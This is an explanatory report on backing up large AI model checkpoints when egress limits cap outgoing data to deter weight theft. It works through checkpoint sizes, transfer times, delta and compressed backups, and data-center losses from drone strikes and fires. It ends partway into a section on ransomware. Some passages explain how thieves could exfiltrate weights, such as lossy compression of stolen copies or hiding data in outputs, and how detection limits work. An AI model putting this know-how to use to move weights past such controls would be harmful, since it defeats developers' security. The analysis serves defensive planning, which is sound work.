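# Backing up AI model checkpoints without sending the weights out in bulk

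## Why backups and egress limits conflict

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies that develop advanced AI therefore guard their weights against theft by rivals, criminals and foreign governments. One safeguard is an egress limit, a hard cap on how much data can leave a facility or network in a given time.

The same companies must also avoid losing the weights. Training a leading model takes months on very expensive computers, and a fire, an outage or a ransomware attack could wipe out the result. The usual protection is a backup in another place. But a backup of a model is a complete copy of its weights, and an egress limit restricts sending that copy over the network just as it restricts a theft.

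### What a backup has to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, which are enough to run the model. Others hold the full training state, which is the weights plus everything a developer needs to resume training exactly. Most of the extra size comes from the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, because it keeps running averages for every weight it adjusts. The training state also records the position in the data, so that a resumed run doesn't repeat or skip examples. The difference matters little to a thief, since both kinds of checkpoint contain the weights.

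Recovery point and recovery time measure how well a backup works. The recovery point is the age of the newest surviving copy when a disaster happens, which determines how much work is lost. If that checkpoint is six hours old, the developer loses six hours of work by the whole training cluster. The recovery time is how long it takes after the disaster to get the model running or training again. A backup can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a tape in a distant vault might hold yesterday's checkpoint but take a week to bring back into service.

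Most failures are small, such as a dead disk or machine, and another copy in the same building can replace what was lost. A site loss destroys or closes a whole facility, along with every copy in it, however many there are. Recovering from that requires a copy somewhere else, which has to be moved out of the building somehow.

### How an egress limit protects weights

Most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, are small enough for an intruder to copy out quickly, and the traffic may not stand out. Model weights are much larger, while the text a model sends its users is tiny by comparison. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) explains how a defender can use this difference by capping outgoing data, though Greenblatt says the ideas "aren't that original" and is unsure who had them first. If the cap is low enough, an intruder who has completely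 taken over the servers still cannot get the weights out through the network, and the servers can go on answering users. The defender only has to count outgoing data, which is much simpler than catching a skilled hacker.

The arithmetic is short. If the weights have size W, the cap is C per day, and the thief controls a fraction f of the outgoing traffic, then the theft takes

T = W / (f × C) days.

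A defender can lower C, or lower f by making it hard to smuggle data inside ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a way to lower f. Their method checks whether the model would have produced each answer from a known random seed, so that hidden data shows up as a deviation. In their example, the servers for a one-terabyte model send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who controls all of that traffic needs about one day to steal the model, but more than 200 days if f is below 0.5%. This delay is useful because a theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff time to step in, and the model may have lost its value by the end of a theft that takes months or years.

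How low C can be set depends on how much data a model legitimately has to send out, which Greenblatt estimated from the amount of data used in training. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) for each of its weights. If customers then ran far more tokens through the model than it saw in training, the developer would have done better to put more computing power into training. Greenblatt therefore expected a developer's best model to process, over its whole life, no more than ten or a hundred times its training tokens, and perhaps fewer. Many of those tokens would be prompts, which are sent to the model and don't add to the outgoing data. He concluded that the number of tokens a top model generates might not be far from the number of its weights.

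Compressing the output allows an even lower limit. The developer places a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the limit and sends out only the information that the weaker model fails to predict. Greenblatt thought a hundredfold saving was plausible, which would bring each token down to about 0.1 bits. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in all, and generates 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Its output would total 25 terabytes at 10 bits per token, but only a quarter of a terabyte at 0.1 bits, which is less than the model itself. The developer could then set a lifetime allowance smaller than the weights, which would prevent any complete copy, including a backup, from ever leaving over the network.

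Greenblatt gave egress limits about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that attackers could not get the weights without defeating the data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. The ratio of weight size to output is less favourable for cheap, heavily used models, which developers train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests and then run at very high volume. He also wrote before models that reason at length became standard. Those models generate many more tokens per answer, although the reasoning counts towards the limit only if it leaves the data center. Egress limits also don't stop an intruder from using the model inside the data center.

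A limit on network egress also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. Greenblatt therefore sketched a building with one entrance, where guards search staff as they leave and nothing else comes out. Taken literally, this rules out removing backup tapes as well as smuggling out a thumb drive. But he also suggested that a developer might train a model in one data center and then physically carry the weights to another to serve users. So even his design needs an authorised way to take out a complete copy, and a backup could leave the same way.

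### Egress limits in use

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025). Its security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was taking weights, and Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time.

The controls were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* lists them first among ten notable protections for its weights. Their stated aim is to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable" rather than impossible, which is more modest than Greenblatt's aim. Anthropic also limited the scope of these protections to non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, excluding the most capable government hackers.

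Another item on the list, which matters at least as much for backups, is Anthropic's use of technical controls to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. This still allows an off-site copy, but only if the other site is also inside the perimeter and protected accordingly. An ordinary commercial backup service would not qualify. None of the ten items deals with backups themselves, which is unsurprising in a list about theft.

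Anthropic kept both controls on the list in its next report, in August 2026, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limit or the storage rule has exceptions for backups or anything else.

### More copies or fewer

Ordinary IT practice commonly follows the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. People who work on weight security instead want to limit where copies are kept. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, advises developers to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems.

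Each extra copy of a model's weights makes it less likely that a disaster will destroy them all but more likely that someone will steal them, since one surviving copy is enough to recover the model and one stolen copy is enough to lose control of it. Suppose that in a given year each copy has a chance p of being destroyed and a chance q of being stolen, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance of losing them all is pⁿ, while the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly n × q when q is small. If p and q are both 1%, going from one copy to three cuts the chance of total loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, but raises the chance of theft from 1 in 100 to almost 3 in 100.

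Extra copies reduce the risk of loss by less than the formula gives, because copies share buildings, administrators and software, and one event can destroy several. A developer that loses its weights can train the model again at great cost, but a developer whose weights are stolen cannot make them secret again. This is a reason to treat theft as the worse harm when comparing the probabilities, although it hardly justifies keeping a single copy in a single building.

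The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of widely used security standards, describes a checkpoint as both the means of recovery for a long training run and "a portable copy of the model". A file that can restart the model on replacement machines can also start it on a thief's machines. Rinberg and colleagues list stealing backups as one way to obtain weights, alongside breaking into development systems.

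An egress limit makes the problem worse because it restricts data by volume, regardless of purpose. A developer could exempt backup traffic from the cap, but an intruder who gained control of the backup system would then gain the exemption too. Inspecting the traffic would not help much, because a properly encrypted backup looks like random noise, and so does a stolen copy that the thief has encrypted. The developer could instead keep the cap and send the backup slowly enough to stay under it, over a period that depends on the size of the checkpoint. But a cap low enough to make theft impractically slow makes a backup of the same weights equally slow, unless the developer finds a way to send less data.

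### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance calls for both isolation and backups, often in the same document. The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with six partner agencies for organisations that run models made by others. It tells them to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for instance in a separate, highly restricted zone. It also tells them to make an encrypted copy of every release of a model and archive it in a tamper-proof location. The encryption keys should be kept in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, so that nobody can reach the keys and the encrypted model in the same place.

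That advice mostly settles who can read a backup, but not how to get the backup past an egress limit, because encrypting a file does not make it smaller.

In the same guidance, the agencies recommend immutable backup storage for disaster recovery, where no administrator can change or delete a copy before a set date. They also recommend that organisations plan for the "irretrievable deletion" of components such as training and validation models once a process that exposed them has finished. An organisation cannot follow both recommendations for the same copy unless it destroys the encryption key and leaves the unreadable file in place.

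RAND has also published a table of controls for model weights. One of them, MW.BR-1, is to back up weights regularly and store the copies in secure locations. Backups enable recovery, which the entry mentions, but they don't prevent theft, and each copy is another target for it. RAND nevertheless lists model theft among the threats that backups mitigate, and says they help prevent unauthorised access and replication. Elsewhere in the table, RAND advises organisations to isolate weight storage from all external access. An organisation following both entries would have to work out for itself how to get a copy to its secure location.

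The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the main security frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which companies commonly use to show customers that their security is good. It judged that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or control over who can access them. In the meantime, it recommended that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. This is sensible for backups too, but it means the second location needs protection as strong as the first.

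NIST has begun work on its own guidance. In July 2026 it opened *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for comment as draft SP 800-239. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines. Its reference design includes a storage zone that may share AI models with external parties, so it treats a model leaving the building as a normal event. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and its cooling, where many causes of site loss arise, to a separate initiative.

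### The SL5 standard

The strictest version of the egress limit comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI developers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's 2024 report. Protection at that level could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The group's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to a billion dollars.

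The design centres on the weight enclave, an isolated network zone in one facility. Systems with direct access to the weights run there, including those used for training and for inference (running the model to produce answers). Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside. The enclave sits within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world.

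Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the outgoing data rate. Thiergart and colleagues chose a physical cap because it holds even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the attack. Their draft sets no figure and lists the right thresholds as an open question. Each organisation should choose a limit that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of its model and the attackers it fears. They say the approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, a developer needs other controls. To reduce the amount of data that crosses, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave, or moving systems that need a lot of data into it.

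Anything too big for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, "with appropriate physical safeguards". Enclaves at different sites may not connect to each other directly over a network, so a developer cannot avoid this rule by building a second enclave and running a cable to it. Thiergart and colleagues discuss the rule mainly as an obstacle to training one model across several sites, and they speculate that daily shipments of media could keep such sites synchronized. They do not discuss backups in this connection, but the rule plainly applies to a full checkpoint. A daily courier could carry one, which would give a recovery point of about a day.

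The draft has little else for someone planning a backup. It supplements SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adds requirements in ten of the catalogue's families. Those ten do not include contingency planning, which covers backups and alternate sites, or media protection, which covers storing and transporting tapes and drives. The draft is partial, so these omissions should not be read as a decision against backups. It lists availability as a security objective alongside confidentiality and integrity, and it notes that hostile states may want to stop a rival from having advanced AI as well as to acquire it themselves. An attacker trying to stop a rival could be satisfied with destroying the weights.

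The full standard may add the missing controls. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build it on existing government baselines, chiefly the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, and they expect most controls from such baselines to apply. The baselines can draw on SP 800-53, which already contains both missing families. Someone would still have to adapt the controls, because a requirement to store backups at an alternate site has different implications when the backup is a set of weights that the rest of the standard is meant to keep in one building.

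Leaving backups to later revisions is harder to defend. Thiergart and colleagues limited version 0.1 to measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, so that the strictest security would be available by 2028 or 2029. A second hardened site is such a measure. A developer that designs its first enclave now, and waits for the later revisions before planning backups, may have no second secure site to hold a copy.

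## How big a checkpoint is and how long a capped link takes to copy it

A developer who wants to send a backup under an egress limit needs to know how large the checkpoint is and how fast the limit lets it travel. A checkpoint is little more than a long list of numbers, so the developer can estimate its size by multiplying the number of weights by the bytes per weight.

### Bytes per weight

A model with a trillion weights stored in a 16-bit format needs two bytes per weight, or 2 terabytes (TB) for the weights alone.

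The full training state is much larger. Training usually keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, known as the master weights, because many updates are so small that a 16-bit number would round them away. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight. One tracks the recent gradients, which are the changes that the training data calls for, and the other tracks their squares. In 32 bits the two averages need twice as many bytes as the master weights, as Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*. Each weight then accounts for 14 bytes:

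- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master weight
- 8 bytes for the two averages

A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up 14 TB. The saved position in the training data adds almost nothing to this. The 16-bit weights are a rounded version of the master weights, so a backup could leave them out and save 2 TB.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a check on the smaller figure. The programmer Simon Willison listed the sizes of four large Chinese models in the blog posts *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025), *DeepSeek V4* (2026), *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The last column is each model's download size divided by its number of weights.

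| Model | Released | Weights | Download | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 959 GB | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 0.54 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 753 billion | 1,510 GB | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 0.56 |

Of the four models, only GLM-5.2 needs two bytes per weight; the others use smaller number formats. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes storing the model's expert layers, which hold most of its weights, in 4 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB, more than three times the size of its actual download. So 2 TB is on the high side for a trillion-weight model in service, and many such models now need only 0.5 to 1 TB.

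Developers rarely publish the size of the training state for a model this large, so the 14 TB figure comes from arithmetic alone, and it depends on the optimizer. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both used a newer optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of two. If Muon handled every weight, the total would fall from 14 TB to 10 TB. Training in 8-bit numbers, which *Ling 1T* describes for a trillion-weight model, saves less because it shrinks the working copy of each weight from two bytes to one but normally leaves the master weights and the averages unchanged.

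Newer formats have therefore shrunk the finished model far more than the training state. If DeepSeek kept its master weights and Muon's average in 32 bits, they came to 12.8 TB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 15 times the size of the download. A capped link therefore delays a developer who needs to back up the training state in the middle of a run much more than a thief who wants only the finished model.

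### Transfer time

The time T to copy a checkpoint of size S over a link with speed r is

T = S / r.

At 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), copying 2 TB of weights takes 23 days and copying 14 TB of training state takes 162 days. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center connection, the same copies take 27 minutes and about 3 hours. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give an example of servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, or about 12 MB/s. A backup that used that whole allowance would take two days for the weights and two weeks for the training state.

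These times also limit the recovery point, because a checkpoint ages during the transfer. If each transfer takes a week and the next one starts as soon as the last one ends, a copy is already a week old when it arrives, and it remains the newest complete copy for another week. If a disaster struck just before the next copy arrived, the developer would lose two weeks of work. In general, the recovery point can be up to two transfer times old.

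### Why a backup takes longer than a theft

A developer sets an egress limit by deciding how long a theft should take. Call that time T, and suppose the thief needs to take S_t bytes. The fastest link that meets the target has a speed of S_t / T. A backup of S_b bytes over the same link then takes

T × S_b / S_t.

This is the shortest possible time, since the backup may have to share the link with the model's answers to users.

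With 2 TB of weights and 14 TB of training state, S_b / S_t is 7. If the cap is set so that stealing the weights takes a year, backing them up also takes a year, and backing up the full training state takes seven. The link then carries about 63 kilobytes per second, or 5.5 gigabytes a day. Few training runs last a year, so the full-state backup would finish long after it was useful.

Better compression of a model's answers could make backups even slower, because it would let a developer serve the same users under a tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports large savings from such compression. If the developer cuts the cap to a tenth, the backup takes ten times as long.

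### Slow enough to catch a thief

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks and safeguards, proposes hardware that limits the speed of a data center's outgoing connections. Copying the weights over these connections should remain possible, for example "to enable regular backups", but should take so long that the developer can detect and stop a theft. The catalogue doesn't give a connection speed, model size or backup schedule.

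The formula shows when this can work. Let D be the time the developer needs to detect and stop a theft, and let I be the interval between backups. The link has to be slower than S_t / D, or the thief will finish first. It also has to be at least as fast as S_b / I, or one backup won't finish before the next is due. Both conditions can hold only if

I > D × S_b / S_t.

This condition depends only on the size of the backup relative to the stolen copy and on how quickly the theft is detected. The model's overall size doesn't matter, because a model twice as large takes twice as long to steal over the same link. The developer can therefore double the link's speed and keep the same schedule.

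If the developer can stop a theft within a day, the link can run at just under 23 MB/s. That allows a backup of the weights about once a day and of the full training state about once a week, so the latest complete backup of the training state can be up to two weeks old. If detection takes 30 days, the link must stay below 0.8 MB/s, and copying takes a month for the weights and 210 days for the training state. The proposal works well for a finished model, whose weights no longer change, and tolerably for a training run if detection is very quick. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues want the cap to hold even when nobody has noticed the attack, so the proposal offers little against the attackers they have in mind.

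In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing a theft each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 10%, the thief's chance of success falls below 1% when the theft takes 44 days. A full-state backup over the same link would take about ten months.

Regular backups may lower p as well. Where large transfers never happen, any large transfer is a warning sign, but a daily backup makes them routine. Having the backup normally fill the link partly offsets this, because stolen data would then delay the backup and the receiving site could raise an alarm. A thief who copies the backup after it leaves the building wouldn't trigger that alarm.

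Gipiškis and colleagues add that rate limits work only if they cover all output connections from every place that stores the weights. The backup site therefore needs a cap too, because a checkpoint that left the first building at 1 MB/s is poorly protected if the second has a fast internet connection. But with the same cap at both sites, restoring the training state over the network takes another 162 days. To avoid that wait, the developer would have to resume training at the backup site or carry the copy back by hand.

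### Exact and degraded copies

The calculations so far assume that the thief and the developer both copy files at full size. Either can compress the files first, but the thief has more freedom to shrink them. Brown and colleagues found that a thief who accepts some loss of quality and some repair work afterwards could use a copy many times smaller than the original. The developer should therefore set S_t to the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. If that copy is a quarter of the 2 TB, a cap that makes theft take a year makes the full-state backup take 28 years.

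A backup meant for resuming a run has to be exact or nearly exact, because a small error in the optimizer's averages can change the next update a lot. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so this can happen when the divisor is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard 8-bit compression method on a million entries from a small language model's training state. For 2,469 of them, the next update changed by more than 1% of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the largest change was 12.9%.

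Zhang and colleagues then designed a safer method that compresses the averages for a weight only if the next update will stay within a set tolerance, and stores the others exactly. This shrank the averages by about 70% in two small models, the larger of which had 125 million weights. The same saving on a trillion-weight model would cut the averages from 8 TB to 2.4 TB. The guarantee covers only the first update after a restore, though they also followed training for 100 updates. That is short compared with a run that lasts months, so a developer would want a much longer test before relying on the method.

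Exact copies also help engineers debug training. DeepSeek-AI built its training software to give bit-for-bit reproducible results, partly so that engineers could trace the cause of a sudden rise in the model's errors. They could not replay a run exactly from an approximate checkpoint. For a released model, an exact copy also ensures that the restored model is the one the developer tested for safety.

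A developer could still keep a degraded copy as insurance, which would be far better than nothing. But a thief would find the same copy useful, so sending it would take at least as long as stealing it.

Lossless compression, which reproduces every bit, saves much less. *BitSnap* (2025) cites savings of up to 21.9% for models such as GPT-2. A saving that large would shrink a 14 TB training state to about 11 TB. The thief can also use lossless compression, so it barely changes the ratio of backup time to theft time.

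### Sending only the changes

A better option is to back up only the differences. Once a full copy is safely off-site, the developer can send just the changes since the last checkpoint, and the other site can use them to rebuild the new one. A thief who has no earlier copy still has to take the whole model, so S_b can be smaller than S_t and the backup can finish sooner than a theft.

How much this saves depends on the kind of training. Srinivasan Ashok (2026), in *ULPack*, compressed the differences between successive checkpoints from eight model families and verified that he could rebuild every checkpoint exactly. During pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the compressed differences were 47% to 58% of the size of a full copy for weights in a 16-bit format (bfloat16). For 32-bit weights they were 71% to 79%, because the last digits of each number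 change almost at random and hardly compress. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports a figure as low as 38% for late checkpoints of Amber, which Srinivasan Ashok also tested.

The savings were much larger during reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The differences took up only 4.5% of a full copy, because reinforcement learning changes the weights so slightly that many of them stay the same after rounding to 16 bits. At that rate, a backup of a 2 TB model would be about 90 GB, which takes roughly a day to send at 1 MB/s instead of 23 days. The 4.5% figure comes from three pairs of checkpoints in one run of a model with a billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

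Backups that store only the differences between checkpoints also get smaller as pre-training goes on. Srinivasan Ashok measured 143 of these differences for a small model, Pythia-70M. They shrank from 84% of the size of a full copy to 52%, mostly in the second half of the run, when the training steps became smaller. A link sized for the later backups would be too slow for the early ones.

In tests on part of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, saving a checkpoint every 5,000 training steps instead of every 10,000 reduced the size of the difference between consecutive checkpoints by only 8%. The developer would have to send twice as many differences, so total traffic would rise by about 85%.

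Srinivasan Ashok tested only weights, and he warns that the optimizer's averages may behave differently. Differences between checkpoints are likely to compress poorly for at least one of them, the average gradient. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, each update keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. Less than 1% of the old average is left after 44 updates, so the average is almost entirely new by a checkpoint a thousand steps later. The average of the squared gradients takes about 4,600 updates to fade that far, so its differences might compress better.

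A chain of differences has weaknesses. The developer first has to send a full copy, either slowly over the link or by courier. Each difference is useless without the checkpoint before it, so one damaged file can make all the later ones unusable until the developer sends a new full copy. A thief who already has an old checkpoint can update it by stealing as little data as the developer sends. If a company fine-tunes a public model, anyone can download the original and would need to steal only the changes.

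### Three kinds of checkpoint

A developer doesn't need the same backup for everything. The table assumes a trillion-weight model and a link capped so that stealing its 2 TB of weights would take one year. The sizes for differences between checkpoints are rough because they apply Srinivasan Ashok's measurements to a much larger model.

| What the developer sends | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
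| Full training state | 14 TB | 7 years |
| Training state without the 16-bit weights | 12 TB | 6 years |
| Differences in the master weights, plus both averages in full | about 11 TB | about 5.5 years |
| The same, with the averages compressed by 70% | about 5.4 TB | about 2.7 years |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 1 year |
| Differences in 16-bit weights, pre-training | about 1 TB | about 6 months |
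| Differences in 16-bit weights, reinforcement learning | about 0.09 TB | 16 days |

**The final weights of a released model** are the most valuable to a thief and the easiest to back up. They don't change, so one complete copy stays current for as long as the model is in use. Until that copy is complete, though, the finished model is in only one building. A year is too long to leave it there, which is a good reason to move this copy by some route other than the capped link. A developer that serves the model in a 4-bit format may also want to save a more precise version, since further training normally starts from that.

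**Milestones** are checkpoints that a developer keeps from earlier points in a run, such as the end of pre-training. Engineers use them to go back to a point before something went wrong, or to start a different version of the model without repeating the whole run. Researchers also use them to study when a model acquires an ability. Srinivasan Ashok estimates that saving the weights of BLOOM every thousand steps would take roughly 30 TB, and that storing only the differences between checkpoints would cut that by about half. Milestones are rarely urgent, so a developer can send a few over a slow link and leave out the rest. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training deserves priority because everything later builds on it.

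**The latest training state** is the hardest to protect because it is the largest of the three and goes out of date within hours. A strictly capped link can't copy it in time for the copy to be useful.

A developer can send less data by copying only the master weights, which total 4 TB, or about 3 TB as differences. After a disaster, engineers would restart the optimizer with empty averages and take small steps until the averages filled up again. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, that would take a few thousand updates. The run would not continue exactly as before and might be unstable at first, but the developer would keep most of the work. At one year per 2 TB, the master weights would still take about 18 months to send as differences, or two years in full.

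## What destroys data centers and their backups

A backup that takes months to send is worth the effort only if it survives an event that destroys the original. AI developers publish little about lost checkpoints, so the best evidence comes from ordinary data centers and cloud services. In several of the cases below, the owner had two or more copies and a single event destroyed them all.

### Drone strikes

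Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, divides its network into regions and each region into several availability zones. Every zone has its own buildings, power and network connections, so an accident in one shouldn't stop the others. Cautious customers keep copies of their data in more than one zone.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone hit near a facility in Bahrain. According to the company's account, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and putting out the fires caused water damage. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.

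On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Customers with copies in two UAE zones might therefore still recover their data, but those with copies in two Bahrain zones had lost both. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what services spread across several zones were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

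Most customers had moved to other regions by then, either by restoring backups or by "copying data that remained accessible", as AWS put it in a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). An AI developer with an egress limit could not count on copying, because only weeks passed between the first strike in Bahrain and the failure of the second zone. That is too little time to send a full training state over a tightly capped link. The developer could lift the cap in an emergency, but then a thief could get it lifted by causing or faking one.

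Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers, each in a different province, on 8, 9 and 11 October 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had six major data centers and regularly practised shutting one down and moving its work to the others. It had not prepared for losing three in four days. Two of the three shut down entirely. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, which one analyst took to mean that it had no spare capacity left.

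A month later Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data and that the other 2.84% was lost. News outlets disagree about what these are percentages of. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes them as shares of the data that the strikes affected. But Yandex's statement, quoted in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), refers to "customer data in Yandex Cloud" without that restriction. An earlier figure also suggests that the percentages are of all customer data. The Russian business daily Ведомости reported in *«Яндекс» почти полностью восстановил доступ к данным клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026) that as of 23 October the company had restored 90.47% of the customer data stored on the platform.

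So the 2.84% probably refers to all customer data. Meduza used the company's report for 2025 to estimate the loss at roughly 100,000 TB. The estimate is rough because Yandex did not disclose the amount of data, the number of customers or its method of calculation (EconoTimes, *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable*, 2026).

Yandex blamed the permanent losses on badly damaged equipment and on customers who had no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. This explanation suits Yandex, which had changed its user agreement on the day of the third strike to disclaim liability for drone attacks. But the company has since begun turning backups on by default for new virtual machines. Cloud customers often don't know that they have to set up backups, or how to do it, as Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Backup Arrangements*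 (2022) had warned four years earlier.

Much of the data that Yandex could not reach in October turned out to be intact. By 2 December the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Disk, its consumer storage service, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Replacing the damaged equipment will take longer, about six months by experts' estimates, and Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers to a new location. An AI developer in the same position might have an intact checkpoint but no working hardware to run it on.

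Redundancy planned for accidents works badly against an enemy. A fire in one data center doesn't make a fire in another more likely, but an attacker who has destroyed one may well target another. A state that wanted to deprive a rival of advanced AI would have a reason to look for the backup too.

### Fires

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out in a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries that supplied backup power. The fire shut down about 700 government systems. Most of them had copies at another site, but G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files, did not. The government permanently lost 858 TB of data, according to a headline linked from ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026).

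Officials said G-Drive was too large, and its storage too slow, for an external backup. It held about as much data as 60 full training states. An AI developer might leave its latest training state out of its backups for the same reason.

In June 2026, Tata Communications reported a much smaller fire at a Delhi data center it co-owns with the data center company STT GDC. Investigators' preliminary explanation was again lithium batteries. The data center used only 1.1 megawatts, but one customer, the SIM card company Matrix Cellular, had trouble recovering 20 years of data, and an internet provider put its damage at $2 million. These details come from ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026).

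Google had network equipment in the Delhi building. On 23 June, more than two weeks after Tata disclosed the fire, Google announced that its staff had gained access to the site. Drives that survive a fire may be out of reach for weeks while investigators work and engineers check that the building is safe. A developer relying on those drives would have to include that wait in its recovery time.

A backup doesn't help if the same fire destroys both it and the original. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centers in Strasbourg. Some customers had paid for backups that turned out to be in the same building. A French court later ordered OVHcloud to compensate one of these customers, because the contract had promised a backup physically isolated from the server.

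### How often it happens

The Energy Incident Register, an independent public database, listed 8 data center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by October. The trade publication DCD reported these figures under the headline *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. At that point the register listed 93 incidents since 2010, 52 of them fires or other heat-related events. Batteries and the equipment that switches to backup power accounted for 22 incidents, and backup generators for 15.

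These counts are weak evidence of a trend, because the register depends on what companies and the press make public. Its editors later raised the total from 93 incidents to 174, almost entirely by adding older incidents that the first version had missed. The number since 2024 rose only from 47 to 50, so the share of incidents since 2024 fell from half to less than a third. The register also gives no rate per data center, and companies have built many data centers since 2024. It mixes accidents with attacks, including two of the three strikes on Yandex.

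The causes of these incidents are even less certain than their number. In 53 of the first 93 incidents, public reports did not identify the equipment that failed. Early reports can also be wrong. According to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026), the first accounts of a May 2025 fire at a data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, mentioned batteries, but investigators traced the fire to an electrical cabinet.

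Uptime Institute (2026), which surveys data center operators, found that major fires have become gradually more frequent, partly because of lithium-ion batteries, and that power problems remain the leading cause of serious outages. A power failure usually stops machines without destroying the data on their disks, so a training run loses the work since its last checkpoint and the time until power returns. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 57% of operators said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000.

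These figures suggest that a developer should expect power failures and plan for a fire, even though most sites will never have a serious one. They don't give the chance that a particular AI data center will burn down in a given year.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A victim with good backups can refuse to pay, so attackers try to destroy the backups first. A typical attack has four stages:

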